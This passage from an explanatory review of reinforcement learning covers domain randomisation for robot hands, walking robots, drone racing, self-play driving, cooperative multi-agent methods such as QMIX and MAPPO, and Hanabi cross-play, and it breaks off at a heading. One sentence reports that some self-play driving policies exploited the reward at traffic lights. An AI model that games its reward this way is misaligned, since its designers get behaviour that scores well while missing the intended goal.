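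Novelty bonuses and self-play are better evidence for generic methods, because neither requires anyone to know the solution. But novelty bonuses only help if seeking novelty leads towards the goal, as it does in Montezuma's Revenge, and self-play needs a task with an opponent whose improvement makes the task harder. If a task has neither feature, someone still has to supply the intermediate steps as rewards, demonstrations or subtasks.

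## Robots, drones and cars trained in randomised simulators

Frequent rewards are often easy to supply in robotics, since a computer can measure at every step whether a block has turned towards its target or a drone has moved closer to the next gate. Experience is harder to get. Real robots are slow and break, and a policy trained in a simulator may fail on the real machine because no simulator matches reality exactly.

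Engineers traditionally computed a machine's motion from equations describing the physics, which avoided trial and error. Many earlier methods for turning objects with robot fingers planned the movement in advance, which required exact models of the hand and the object, as Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues explain in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). *DeepPilot* (2020) describes a similar pipeline for drone racing, in which the drone locates the gates, estimates its own position and speed, plans a path and then follows it. Drones often follow the path using model predictive control (MPC). The controller uses a model of the drone to compute the best commands for the next short stretch of flight, carries out the first one and then repeats the calculation.

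These habits show what engineers trusted, but not what they expected of reinforcement learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues say their results contradict "a common belief" about what current reinforcement learning could do on real robots, but they don't say who held it.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation deals with a simulator's errors by training in many different versions of it. At the start of each attempt, the program draws properties such as friction and mass from a distribution $p$. If μ stands for one set of properties, training maximises

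$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim p}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta,\,\mu}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right]$$

The inner average is the expected return in one version of the simulator, and the outer one averages that return over all the versions. PPO can maximise the outer average without any changes, as it did when OpenAI randomised the health and speed of units in Dota. Researchers hope that a policy that works across the whole range of versions will also work in the real world.

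Suppose a robot hand has one minute to turn a block as many times as it can. A light grip allows quick turns but drops slippery blocks, while a firm grip is slower but always works. Half of the simulated blocks have 0.7 times the normal friction and half have 1.3 times, and the two kinds look the same.

| Behaviour | Turns, slippery block | Turns, rough block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grip | 0 | 10 | 5 |
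| Firm grip | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Firm grip at first, then a light one if the block doesn't slip | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |

A policy trained only on rough blocks would learn a light grip and drop slippery ones. If friction is randomised during training, a policy without memory would learn a firm grip, but a policy with memory can do better by adjusting its grip to how the block behaves in the first few seconds.

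The learned behaviour also depends on the distribution chosen for training. If only one block in ten were slippery, the light grip would average 9 turns and the adaptive behaviour 8.7, so training would favour the light grip even though it fails on slippery blocks.

### OpenAI's block-turning hand

OpenAI tested the method on the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it was hard to control. OpenAI's system, Dactyl, had to use the hand to turn a block to a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand had reached 50 targets, dropped the block or gone 80 seconds without reaching a target.

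The team trained the policy with PPO on Rapid, the software that trained OpenAI Five, unmodified. The policy, an LSTM, earned reward for turning the block towards the target, earned 5 more points for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block. About 12 times a second, it chose how far to move each joint, and a conventional controller running about 1,000 times a second carried out the movement. During training, the value network also received exact information from the simulator that the team couldn't measure on the real hand.

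The simulator multiplied friction by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, masses by 0.5 to 1.5 and the damping of the joints by 0.3 to 3. It also added noise to the observations, delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block. To see which of these mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies without some of them and ran each policy ten times on the real hand:

| Training | Median successes | Mean successes |
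|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised, policy with memory | 13 | 18.8 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| No randomised physics | 2 | 3.5 |
| No delays, motor slack or random pushes | 2 | 3.5 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 | 1.1 |
| Everything randomised, policy without memory | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Everything randomised, no memory in either network | 3 | 4.6 |

The evidence for randomisation is strong, because OpenAI alternated between the first five policies on the same robot. It tested the policies without memory at other times, which makes the evidence that memory helps weaker, because the robot's condition changed a lot. When OpenAI tried its original policy again the following year, after modifying the hand and its surroundings, the median had fallen from 13 to 2, a drop as large as the supposed effect of memory.

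The simulation results are better evidence that memory helps. In simulation, the policy with memory outperformed the one without it when the physics varied, and the two did equally well when it didn't. After the LSTM had handled a block for five seconds, its hidden state was also enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

Randomisation increased the simulated experience needed to learn to turn the block from about 3 years to about 100, which took 50 hours of real time. Even with randomisation, the policy did worse on the real hand, with a median of 13 successes compared with 50 in simulation. Andrychowicz and colleagues say the task is beyond existing methods that don't use learning, but they report no test of a planner on the same hand.

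### The Rubik's Cube hand

A year later the same hand learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), a conventional program, the Kociemba solver, chose the sequence of moves, and the policy learned to carry out each move by flipping the whole cube or turning its top face. Existing software can easily plan the twenty or so moves needed, so the difficult part was handling the cube.

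The team had spent months tuning the randomisation for the block by hand, so it developed an algorithm to do this, called automatic domain randomisation:

1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, with settings measured on the real robot.
2. The algorithm regularly picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the edge of its current range while drawing the others at random.
3. If the policy succeeds often enough at that edge, the algorithm widens the range. If it fails too often, the range shrinks.

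By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth. The expanding ranges work as a curriculum. On the block task, a policy trained this way learned faster than policies trained with a fixed amount of randomisation. After equal training, it also had a median of 11.5 successes on the real hand, against 1 for a policy trained with hand-chosen ranges. However, the team hadn't retuned those ranges after the robot changed, so the comparison doesn't show hand-tuning at its best.

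Each policy had ten trials at solving the cube from one fixed scramble. Solving the full scramble took 26 quarter-turns, the most any cube needs, and solving half of it took 15.

| Training | Source of the face angles | Mean moves completed | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
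| Automatic, months | Sensors inside the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months, widest ranges | Sensors inside the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best result on the hardest scramble was two successes in ten attempts, using a cube that transmitted its own state electronically. The policy had trained on about 13,000 years of experience. Akkaya and colleagues had also improved their model of the tendons in the fingers, which raised performance significantly, so careful modelling still helped even with randomisation.

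The cube experiments show more clearly what memory does. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took roughly 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. Erasing the LSTM's memory partway through slowed the next flip again, and the policy then recovered. The policy had learned to measure the physics as it went along, without being rewarded for it.

### Walking in minutes

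Months of training are a serious obstacle for a method whose design takes a lot of trial and error. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, shortened training by simulating thousands of robots and running the learning on the same graphics processor. The four-legged robot ANYmal learned to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in about 20. Earlier learned controllers for rough terrain had taken 12 to 120 hours to train. The policies then worked on the real robot.

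The learning rule was PPO with a few adjustments. Each robot contributed only a short stretch of experience to each update. Learning worked poorly when that stretch was shorter than 25 steps, or half a second, because the advantage estimator needs rewards from several consecutive steps.

The set-up contained more knowledge of the task. Robots that crossed their patch of terrain moved up to a harder one, and those that covered less than half the required distance moved down. Rudin and colleagues found that starting on easier ground was essential. They also varied friction between 0.5 and 1.25, pushed the robots every ten seconds and used a neural network to imitate the real motors. The reward had nine terms, most of them for following speed commands or avoiding jerky movements. Nothing in the reward or the actions prescribed a gait, although some earlier designs had built one in.

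The simulator they used, Isaac Gym, also made OpenAI's hand experiments easier to repeat. *Isaac Gym* (2021) reports simulated results on the block-turning task for policies with and without memory, but leaves out the delays and motor slack that OpenAI had found important on the real hand.

### Racing against champions

In 2019 the best two teams in a major autonomous drone racing competition took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to finish the course. *AlphaPilot*, a 2021 paper about that competition, still described autonomous drones as far from human performance. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) then reported races between a drone called Swift and three human champions. Swift won 15 of 25 races and recorded the fastest time, half a second ahead of the best human time.

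Swift's control policy was a small two-layer network trained in simulation with on-policy reinforcement learning, the family that includes PPO. The reward encouraged the drone to move towards the next gate and keep it in the camera's view. Other parts of Swift were more specialised. A separate perception system found the gates in the camera images, compared them with a map of the track and combined the result with motion sensor data to estimate the drone's position.

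The team corrected the simulator with data from the real drone rather than relying on wide randomisation. They flew the drone around the track, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, and added those errors to the simulator before training further. The policy was well adapted to that drone and track, but a change in lighting could make the drone's perception system fail.

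Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, though its camera took only 30 images a second and theirs took 120. It had no information about its opponent's position. Of its ten losses, four came from colliding with the other drone, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower.

### Why it beat optimal control

Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared reinforcement learning directly with two methods from optimal control. Trajectory tracking spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight and then uses MPC to follow it exactly. Contouring control follows an approximate path but decides during the flight how fast to move along it. The team tested all three in the simple simulator used to design them, in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone:

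| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Optimal control was slightly faster when its model was correct, but it left little motor power for correcting unexpected errors, because the theoretically fastest flight uses all the power the motors have.

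Song and colleagues then asked whether reinforcement learning was better at optimising or had a better objective to optimise. When they trained a policy to follow the planned trajectory, using the same cost as MPC, it followed it less accurately than MPC did, and both did badly in the realistic simulator. They next gave the same learning algorithm its usual reward:

$$r_k = \|g_k - p_{k-1}\| - \|g_k - p_k\| - b\,\|\omega_k\|$$

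Here $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and the last term is a small penalty for rotating quickly. A drone that moves 0.3 metres closer to the gate's centre receives a reward of 0.3, minus the penalty. The policy trained on this reward passed every gate in the realistic simulator, even without domain randomisation. The advantage therefore came from the objective, because reinforcement learning could optimise progress through the gates directly, while optimal control first needed a planned path.

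This result is a counterexample to the case for hierarchy. A planner that hands a path to a controller is a two-level system, and here the division ruled out good responses to unexpected conditions. Optimal control can still fly the course. Earlier work had completed it reliably in 6.12 seconds by limiting the motors' thrust, about 14% longer than the learned policy took, and in 5.8 seconds with contouring control tuned by an expert, about 8% longer. Angel Romero, who co-wrote the comparison, had also led the work on contouring control, so the team had expertise in the rival method.

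In the same study, a learned policy also beat the lap times of the three champions who raced Swift, but external cameras measured its position almost perfectly, so Swift's races are the fairer comparison with people. The approach has since become well established, and *Race to Recovery* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated way to control vehicles at the limit of their grip.

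### Driving by self-play

Ordinary driving requires less extreme control but involves many other road users. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) provided these through self-play, with one policy controlling all the cars. The policy learned with PPO, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) confirms. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, randomised the driving conditions and produced 42 years of driving experience an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. Its cars covered 1.6 billion kilometres in training.

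The driving policy in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* beat the previous best systems on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic, although it had never trained on human data. The paper also reports that the policy drove in simulation for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. That is impressive for a standard learning rule, but the figure measures safety among simulated cars, not on public roads.

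Later work suggests that the details of the set-up matter a great deal. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies on a detailed map of a real city, but they performed worse than GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks. Some policies exploited the reward at traffic lights, and the reward gave no reason to stop at stop signs.

Self-play may not be essential either. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy that controlled one car with versions that also controlled up to ten others, using the same simulator and PPO objective. Self-play brought no consistent advantage, even with twice as many updates, apparently because the other traffic in that simulator was already varied enough.

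GIGAFLOW's driving skill can also be transferred to a network that drives from camera images. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a GIGAFLOW policy taught an image-based student network what to do in situations the student had got into. On a more realistic benchmark, students that practised in traffic with copies of themselves scored 3.1 points more than students that practised alone, and 14.6 points more than students that only copied recorded driving. The trial and error could therefore take place in a fast, abstract simulator, with realistic images needed only later.

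### Is learning from scratch impossible?

*MQE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested six tasks in which two simulated four-legged robots had to cooperate, such as passing through a narrow gate without colliding, herding sheep and pushing a heavy box. It used three algorithms, including a multi-agent version of PPO, in two settings. In one, the new policy sent speed commands to a pretrained walking policy. In the other, it controlled the joints directly and had to learn to walk as well.

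The layered robots got through the narrow gate and completed a seesaw task, while the robots trained from scratch did poorly. Xiong and colleagues concluded that end-to-end learning in multi-robot tasks is "impossible".

The experiment doesn't show that learning to walk and cooperate together is out of reach, because its training budget may have been too small for walking alone. Each run lasted 40 million steps, which is less than an hour of simulation on one graphics card at the speed the paper reports. In their tests of batch size, Rudin and colleagues used between 74 and 295 million samples to teach a single robot to walk, without any partner or task, though steps in the two studies aren't exactly equivalent.

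The comparison was uneven in two other ways. The 40 million steps didn't include the experience used to train the ready-made walking policy. And the robots that started from scratch received no rewards for walking well, because Xiong and colleagues argued that such rewards require speed commands, which the tasks didn't provide. But Rudin and colleagues also penalised high torques, sudden joint movements and collisions, none of which depend on a commanded speed. A fairer test would give both versions the same total experience and include those penalties. In their conclusion, Xiong and colleagues more cautiously claim a "relative speed advantage" for the layered approach.

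Layering is common in robotics because one walking policy can serve many tasks without being retrained for each. But the layered robots failed at pushing the box and at football, probably because commands to a walking policy can't express how to push or kick. Fixed options impose this kind of limit permanently. Most of the successful systems in this field also use some layering. Dactyl's and ANYmal's policies sent their movements to conventional joint controllers, and a solver chose the moves that the Rubik's Cube policy carried out.

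### Where there is no good simulator

All of these successes depended on a simulator fast enough to provide the experience and accurate enough for the learned behaviour to transfer to the real world. One real robot hand would have needed 100 years to collect the experience Dactyl used.

Researchers who train on the robot itself have to choose a different algorithm or a simpler task. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk without using a simulator. Long periods of trial and error can damage a robot, so they developed an algorithm that needed only a modest number of attempts and little tuning. Training without a simulator made data efficiency important, but a general-purpose algorithm was still enough. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that earlier teams who trained directly on physical robot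 hands had time for only a handful of trials and achieved only very simple behaviour.

A fast simulator can still be wrong in ways that matter. Dactyl never managed more than a few rotations in a row with a ball, perhaps because the team hadn't randomised the properties that affect rolling. Randomisation only helps when the simulator's errors are among the variations someone chose to include, or resemble them.

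For cars, the hardest thing to simulate is other people. Drivers trained by self-play learn to drive among copies of themselves, and *SPACeR* (2025) identifies the resulting difference from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads. For example, if only one of two drivers has learned the local custom, each can expect the other to give way. *SPACeR* uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a small amount of human driving data. Another gap, according to *TerraZero* (2026), is that GIGAFLOW trained only on artificial maps with cars that all handled the same way.

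## Cooperation: standard PPO against algorithms built for teams

Unlike drivers, who mostly need to keep out of each other's way, members of a team have to achieve something together. Researchers have given two reasons to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to struggle with this.

One difficulty is that teammates keep changing while they learn. Suppose a footballer learns to pass to the left because a teammate usually runs there. If the teammate then learns to run to the right, passing to the left no longer works, even though the rules of the game are the same. An agent that treats its teammates as part of its surroundings is learning in surroundings that keep changing, so the usual proofs that learning converges no longer apply.

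The other is that a shared reward doesn't show who earned it. A goal rewards the striker and an idle defender equally. If ten agents affect the reward independently and by similar amounts, then for each agent, about 90% of the variation in the reward comes from the other nine. OpenAI Five began with mostly individual rewards and shared them more as training went on, but the standard research tests of teamwork give every agent the same reward from the start.

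### Value decomposition and QMIX

Many algorithms built for teams extend Q-learning, which picks the action with the highest estimated return. This quickly becomes unmanageable for a whole team, since ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. Value decomposition gives each agent its own estimate, $Q_i$, based on what that agent can see, and combines these into a team estimate, $Q_{tot}$. As training fits $Q_{tot}$ to the shared reward, the individual estimates come to reflect what each agent's action contributes.

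The simplest version, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds up the individual estimates. QMIX is more flexible. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allow any combination that satisfies

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

In words, raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. So if each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate, the resulting joint action has the highest $Q_{tot}$. A "mixing" network combines the agents' estimates using non-negative weights, which other networks set from the full state of the game. After training, the agents need neither these networks nor the full state, because each acts on its own estimates.

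A two-step game shows how the extra flexibility helps. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play. In the first, they earn 7 whatever they do. In the second, they earn 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN adds up individual values, and the best fit it can get this way estimates the second game's best outcome at 6.5 instead of 8, so it chooses the first game and earns 7. QMIX can represent the second game exactly and earns 8.

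QMIX has limits too. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a game with these rewards, in which two robots catch their prey only if both hunt:

| | Robot 2 hunts | Robot 2 sleeps | Robot 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 hunts | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Robot 1 sleeps | −12 | 0 | 0 |
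| Robot 1 plays | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Hunting is a robot's best action if its partner hunts and its worst if the partner doesn't. QMIX can't represent this, because its constraint forces each robot to rank its own actions the same way whatever the partner does. It may end up with a reward of 0 and estimate that hunting together would give −12. This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. A robot that hunts while its partner does something else gets −12, and learns to avoid hunting before the two ever hunt together.

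Hu and colleagues got QMIX to learn to hunt without changing the algorithm. They used reward shaping, replacing each reward of −12 with −0.5.

### Two ways to use PPO in a team

Independent PPO (IPPO) runs ordinary PPO for each agent on the shared reward, with no component designed for either problem. Each agent's policy and value function take only that agent's observations as input. The agents usually share one set of weights, as OpenAI Five's heroes did.

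Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from standard PPO only in that its value function receives the state of the whole game during training. Each policy still receives only its own agent's observations, so the agents can act without the extra information after training. If the state shows that a teammate is about to win a fight, the value estimate already includes the expected reward, and PPO is less likely to credit that reward to whatever the agent happened to be doing.

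A centralised value function is arguably still generic. The learning rule is still PPO, which doesn't assume that a team's value splits into individual values. The technique isn't specific to teams either, since OpenAI also gave the value network extra information when it trained a single robot hand. But it requires a simulator that can provide access to the whole state, and someone has to decide what information to give the value network.

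Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, found that the choice of input mattered in StarCraft. Joining all the agents' observations made the input very long and worked badly. The game's summary of the state left out details such as which actions an agent could take, and did less well on hard maps. The best input combined the summary with the agent's own observation, without the duplicated parts. MAPPO is therefore a generic learning rule with a helpful training set-up, and IPPO is the cleaner test of whether plain PPO is enough.

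### StarCraft battles

Rashid and colleagues also built the best-known test, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which uses only small battles from StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is nearby, and the team fights an army run by the game's scripted AI. The team earns reward for damage, kills and winning. In the first experiments QMIX did best overall, while COMA, a policy gradient method with its own technique for assigning credit, did much worse. These results gave some support to the belief that policy gradients were a poor choice for teams.

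*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that independent PPO (IPPO) beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps. IPPO won 80% of its battles on one of them, corridor, where six units face 24. Without clipping, it did poorly on all six maps in the ablation, and lowering the learning rate instead didn't help. Clipping may stop agents from changing too abruptly for their teammates to adapt. IPPO failed in a small hunting game with a penalty for hunting alone, so it has the same weakness as QMIX. StarCraft doesn't seem to expose this weakness, perhaps because the agents can coordinate over several steps rather than all at once.

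Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 23 maps and gave QMIX a search over settings as large as PPO's. IPPO and MAPPO did at least as well on most maps. Hu and colleagues then showed how much better QMIX could be. They changed the optimiser, learned from rewards over several steps, kept a smaller store of old experience and adjusted how long the agents explored. These are the median win rates on six of the harder maps:

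| Map | QMIX (Yu) | IPPO (Yu) | MAPPO (Yu) | QMIX (Hu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Marines against 6 | 76% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 39% | 70% | 94% | 100% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 88% | 87% | 91% | 100% |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 83% | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 9% | 84% | 88% | 84% |
| Corridor | 84% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The last column comes from a separate study with almost the same settings on every map, so small differences mean little. When Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX for each map separately, it won at least 90% of its games on every map. PPO's large lead on the Marine and Hydralisk maps was therefore mostly over a weaker version of QMIX.

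Differences between implementations can be larger than differences between algorithms. On the corridor map, reported win rates range from 0% to 100% for both QMIX and MAPPO. MAPPO's 0% comes from an earlier study that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite. These experiments show that value decomposition is unnecessary for winning such battles, but they don't show that it's worse.

Hu and colleagues also found some evidence for the special structure. They took two policy-based methods with a mixing network in the value function and removed the constraint on the network's weights, and both methods did worse. They argue that the constraint suits StarCraft because the reward for damage divides naturally among the units that inflicted it. If so, StarCraft is also a fairly easy test of credit assignment.

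### How much coordination did the maps require?

*SMACv2* (2022) raised a more serious doubt about the benchmark. It describes agents that could observe only their own identity and the number of steps since the battle began, not enemies, teammates or their own health. They did as well as agents with normal observations on easy maps, and still won a meaningful share of battles on some hard ones.

The battles evidently varied so little that a team could often win by memorising a sequence of moves, although Rashid and colleagues had listed randomness among the benchmark's features because the enemy's behaviour and the delay between shots vary. A high win rate on these maps may therefore be weak evidence that agents can respond to each other. This weakens the cases for PPO and QMIX equally. SMACv2 also introduced new battles with random units and starting positions.

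### Football, and the settings that mattered

Yu and colleagues tested PPO on three other benchmarks. In the particle worlds, simple two-dimensional tasks such as spreading out to cover a set of landmarks, MAPPO did about as well as QMIX.

In Google Research Football, PPO scored more often than CDS and far more often than QMIX. The agents practised short attacking drills against scripted opponents, with extra rewards for progress. With three attackers against one defender, PPO scored in 88% of attempts, compared with 8% for QMIX and 77% for CDS, a specialised method that adds a reward of its own. In the harder of two counterattack drills, the figures were 77%, 3% and 58%. Each player could observe the whole game, so there was no difference between IPPO and MAPPO. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls such drills "toy settings". It says the first system claimed to master the full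 eleven-a-side game from scratch was TiZero, which needed 45 days of training on a large amount of hardware.

PPO's earlier poor reputation in teams may owe something to settings that researchers had carried over from single-agent tasks. Yu and colleagues identified several that mattered:

- Rescaling the value function's targets by their running mean and spread never hurt, and often helped a lot.
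- Single-agent robot tasks commonly make tens of passes over each batch of data. In teams, 5 or 10 passes worked on difficult maps, while 15 led to consistently worse policies.
- Learning from the whole batch at once gave the best result on 22 of the 23 StarCraft maps. Splitting it into four parts did much worse.
- Clipping limits of 0.2 or above often gave worse results. A limit of 0.05 was slower but steadier.
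- Batches below a certain size led to poor final results, while much larger ones could waste experience.

Yu and colleagues suggest that fewer training passes over the same data and tighter clipping help because each agent's teammates then change their behaviour more slowly. The experiments show that these settings matter but don't test this explanation. The settings aren't specific to StarCraft or football, and a designer can adjust them without knowing how to win either game.

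### Which methods lead now

Recent papers usually treat MAPPO as the main baseline. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its method, MACA, won significantly more battles on SMACv2 than every rival, including MAPPO and a version of PPO with a mixing network. In the same study, IPPO and MAPPO remained competitive on most of the original maps. *MARPO* (2025) also reports higher win rates than MAPPO on SMACv2, but in football its method learned faster at first and ended at about the same level as MAPPO.

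In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), MAPPO finished ahead of the paper's own method with five agents but behind it with ten. IPPO did badly throughout. It never won on a map with three Marines on each side, where Yu and colleagues' version of IPPO won every battle. That map is one of the easiest, so the difference must come from the set-up or the implementation.

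Researchers still use the original maps. *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025) extends PPO with a way of dividing credit among agents and reports better results than MAPPO on five of them. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the hardest maps alongside football drills.

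No single method performs best on every task. On SMACv2, the best reported results come from methods that add something to a policy gradient, which suggests that specialised credit assignment still helps when the battles vary. But each comparison comes from the paper that introduced the winning method. Given the history of QMIX and MAPPO on the corridor map, it would be reasonable to wait for someone else to tune the baselines.

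### Hanabi: copies and strangers

All these scores are for agents that trained together. Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players, shows why this matters. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's cards except their own. They take turns to play a card, discard one or give one of a limited number of hints about another player's hand. The maximum score is 25.

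In Yu and colleagues' Hanabi tests, MAPPO averaged 23.9 points with two players and 23.0 with five. SAD, a form of Q-learning that had already done well in the game, averaged 23.9 and 22.1. IPPO scored 24.0 with two players but only 20.8 with five, so MAPPO's centralised value function seems to help more in larger teams.

A team can reach such scores using a private code. A hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card" because the agents happened to settle on that meaning during training. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes such codes as arbitrary conventions that work only among agents that trained together. Researchers test for them by comparing self-play, where an agent plays with its training partners, to cross-play, where it plays with agents from a separate training run.

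*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a one-move game in which two players each choose red, blue or stop. They earn 2 if they choose the same colour, −2 if they choose different colours and 1 if either chooses stop. Every team that trains together can learn to earn 2, but half the teams might settle on red and half on blue. Players paired at random from different teams would then average 0, less than the 1 they would earn by choosing stop.

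Specialised algorithms are designed to prevent private codes. Other-Play, for instance, swaps interchangeable features such as card colours during training, so that no convention can depend on a particular colour. Someone has to specify which features are interchangeable. Off-belief learning trains agents to interpret a partner's moves without relying on conventions.

Forkel and colleagues instead used plain IPPO and raised its entropy bonus, the standard reward for keeping a policy random. In the one-move game, a partner who chooses at random makes red worth 1/3 on average and stop worth 1, so an agent with an unpredictable partner learns not to rely on a code. After training, the agents always take their most probable action, which removes the randomness. In Hanabi the effect was dramatic:

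| Players | Low bonus, self-play | Low bonus, cross-play | High bonus, self-play | High bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 24.8 | 3.6 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| 4 | 24.6 | 0.3 | 24.3 | 24.1 |
| 5 | 24.1 | 0.3 | 23.3 | 21.3 |

The low bonus was 0.01, and the high one was 0.05, or 0.08 with five players. With four players, agents trained with the low bonus were nearly perfect among themselves but scored almost nothing with agents they had not trained with, and raising the bonus fixed most of this problem. The two-player score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from a form of off-belief learning. With three players, plain IPPO scored slightly less than the paper's own version of off-belief learning (24.28 against 24.47) and overtook it only with a network design borrowed from that method.

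This is a clear case of researchers building special methods for a problem that a standard algorithm could largely solve with a different setting. But the fix doesn't carry over to every game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, Forkel and colleagues closed the gap between self-play and cross-play only by raising the bonus so high that the agents could barely play. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) found that no setting closed the gap in a card game or a foraging task, although the gap became small in the foraging task. In a cooking game, it closed only after self-play performance had become much worse.

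Other-Play looks more promising in Yokai. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) combined it with IPPO in 22 versions that differed in details such as the network and learning rate. Eleven played too badly to be useful. The other eleven all averaged at least 5 points in self-play, and their agents scored 4.89 with separately trained agents of the same version and 4.85 with agents of different versions.

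Presenting the game as text may also help agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The agent in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reads the game this way and trained by ordinary self-play, yet it did as well with separately trained copies of itself as with the partners it trained with.

Most of these unfamiliar partners had learned the same game with the same algorithm, so they are much easier to play with than people are. Earlier specialised methods also improved play with bots that imitate humans, but Forkel and colleagues paired their high-entropy agents only with one another.

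## Hidden information and opponents: self-play against game-theoretic methods

Even unfamiliar partners in Hanabi want the same result, but an opponent in a competitive game gains by exploiting an agent's weaknesses. If the game also hides information, a player who always acts the same way in the same situation reveals that information, which is why poker players bluff. Good play in such games has to be partly random, with the right probabilities.

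MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly beat policy gradients in games with hidden information. The assumption was reasonable because ordinary self-play can fail completely even in very simple games.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, the hidden information is the other player's choice. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, and an agent plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Against a copy of itself, paper earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average, rock earns −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so a policy gradient makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors earns the most, and once scissors is common, rock does. The agent keeps learning to beat its current self but gets no closer to the even mixture, which nobody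 can beat on average.

Exploitability measures how far a policy is from being unbeatable. It is the amount that a worst-case opponent, who knows the policy and replies as well as possible, wins on average when playing half the games in each seat:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the first player's expected return, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the agent's policies in the two seats. The best reply to the mixture above is to play paper every time, which earns 0.3 from either seat, so the exploitability is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and the even mixture has 0. A pair of policies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

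### Three methods from game theory

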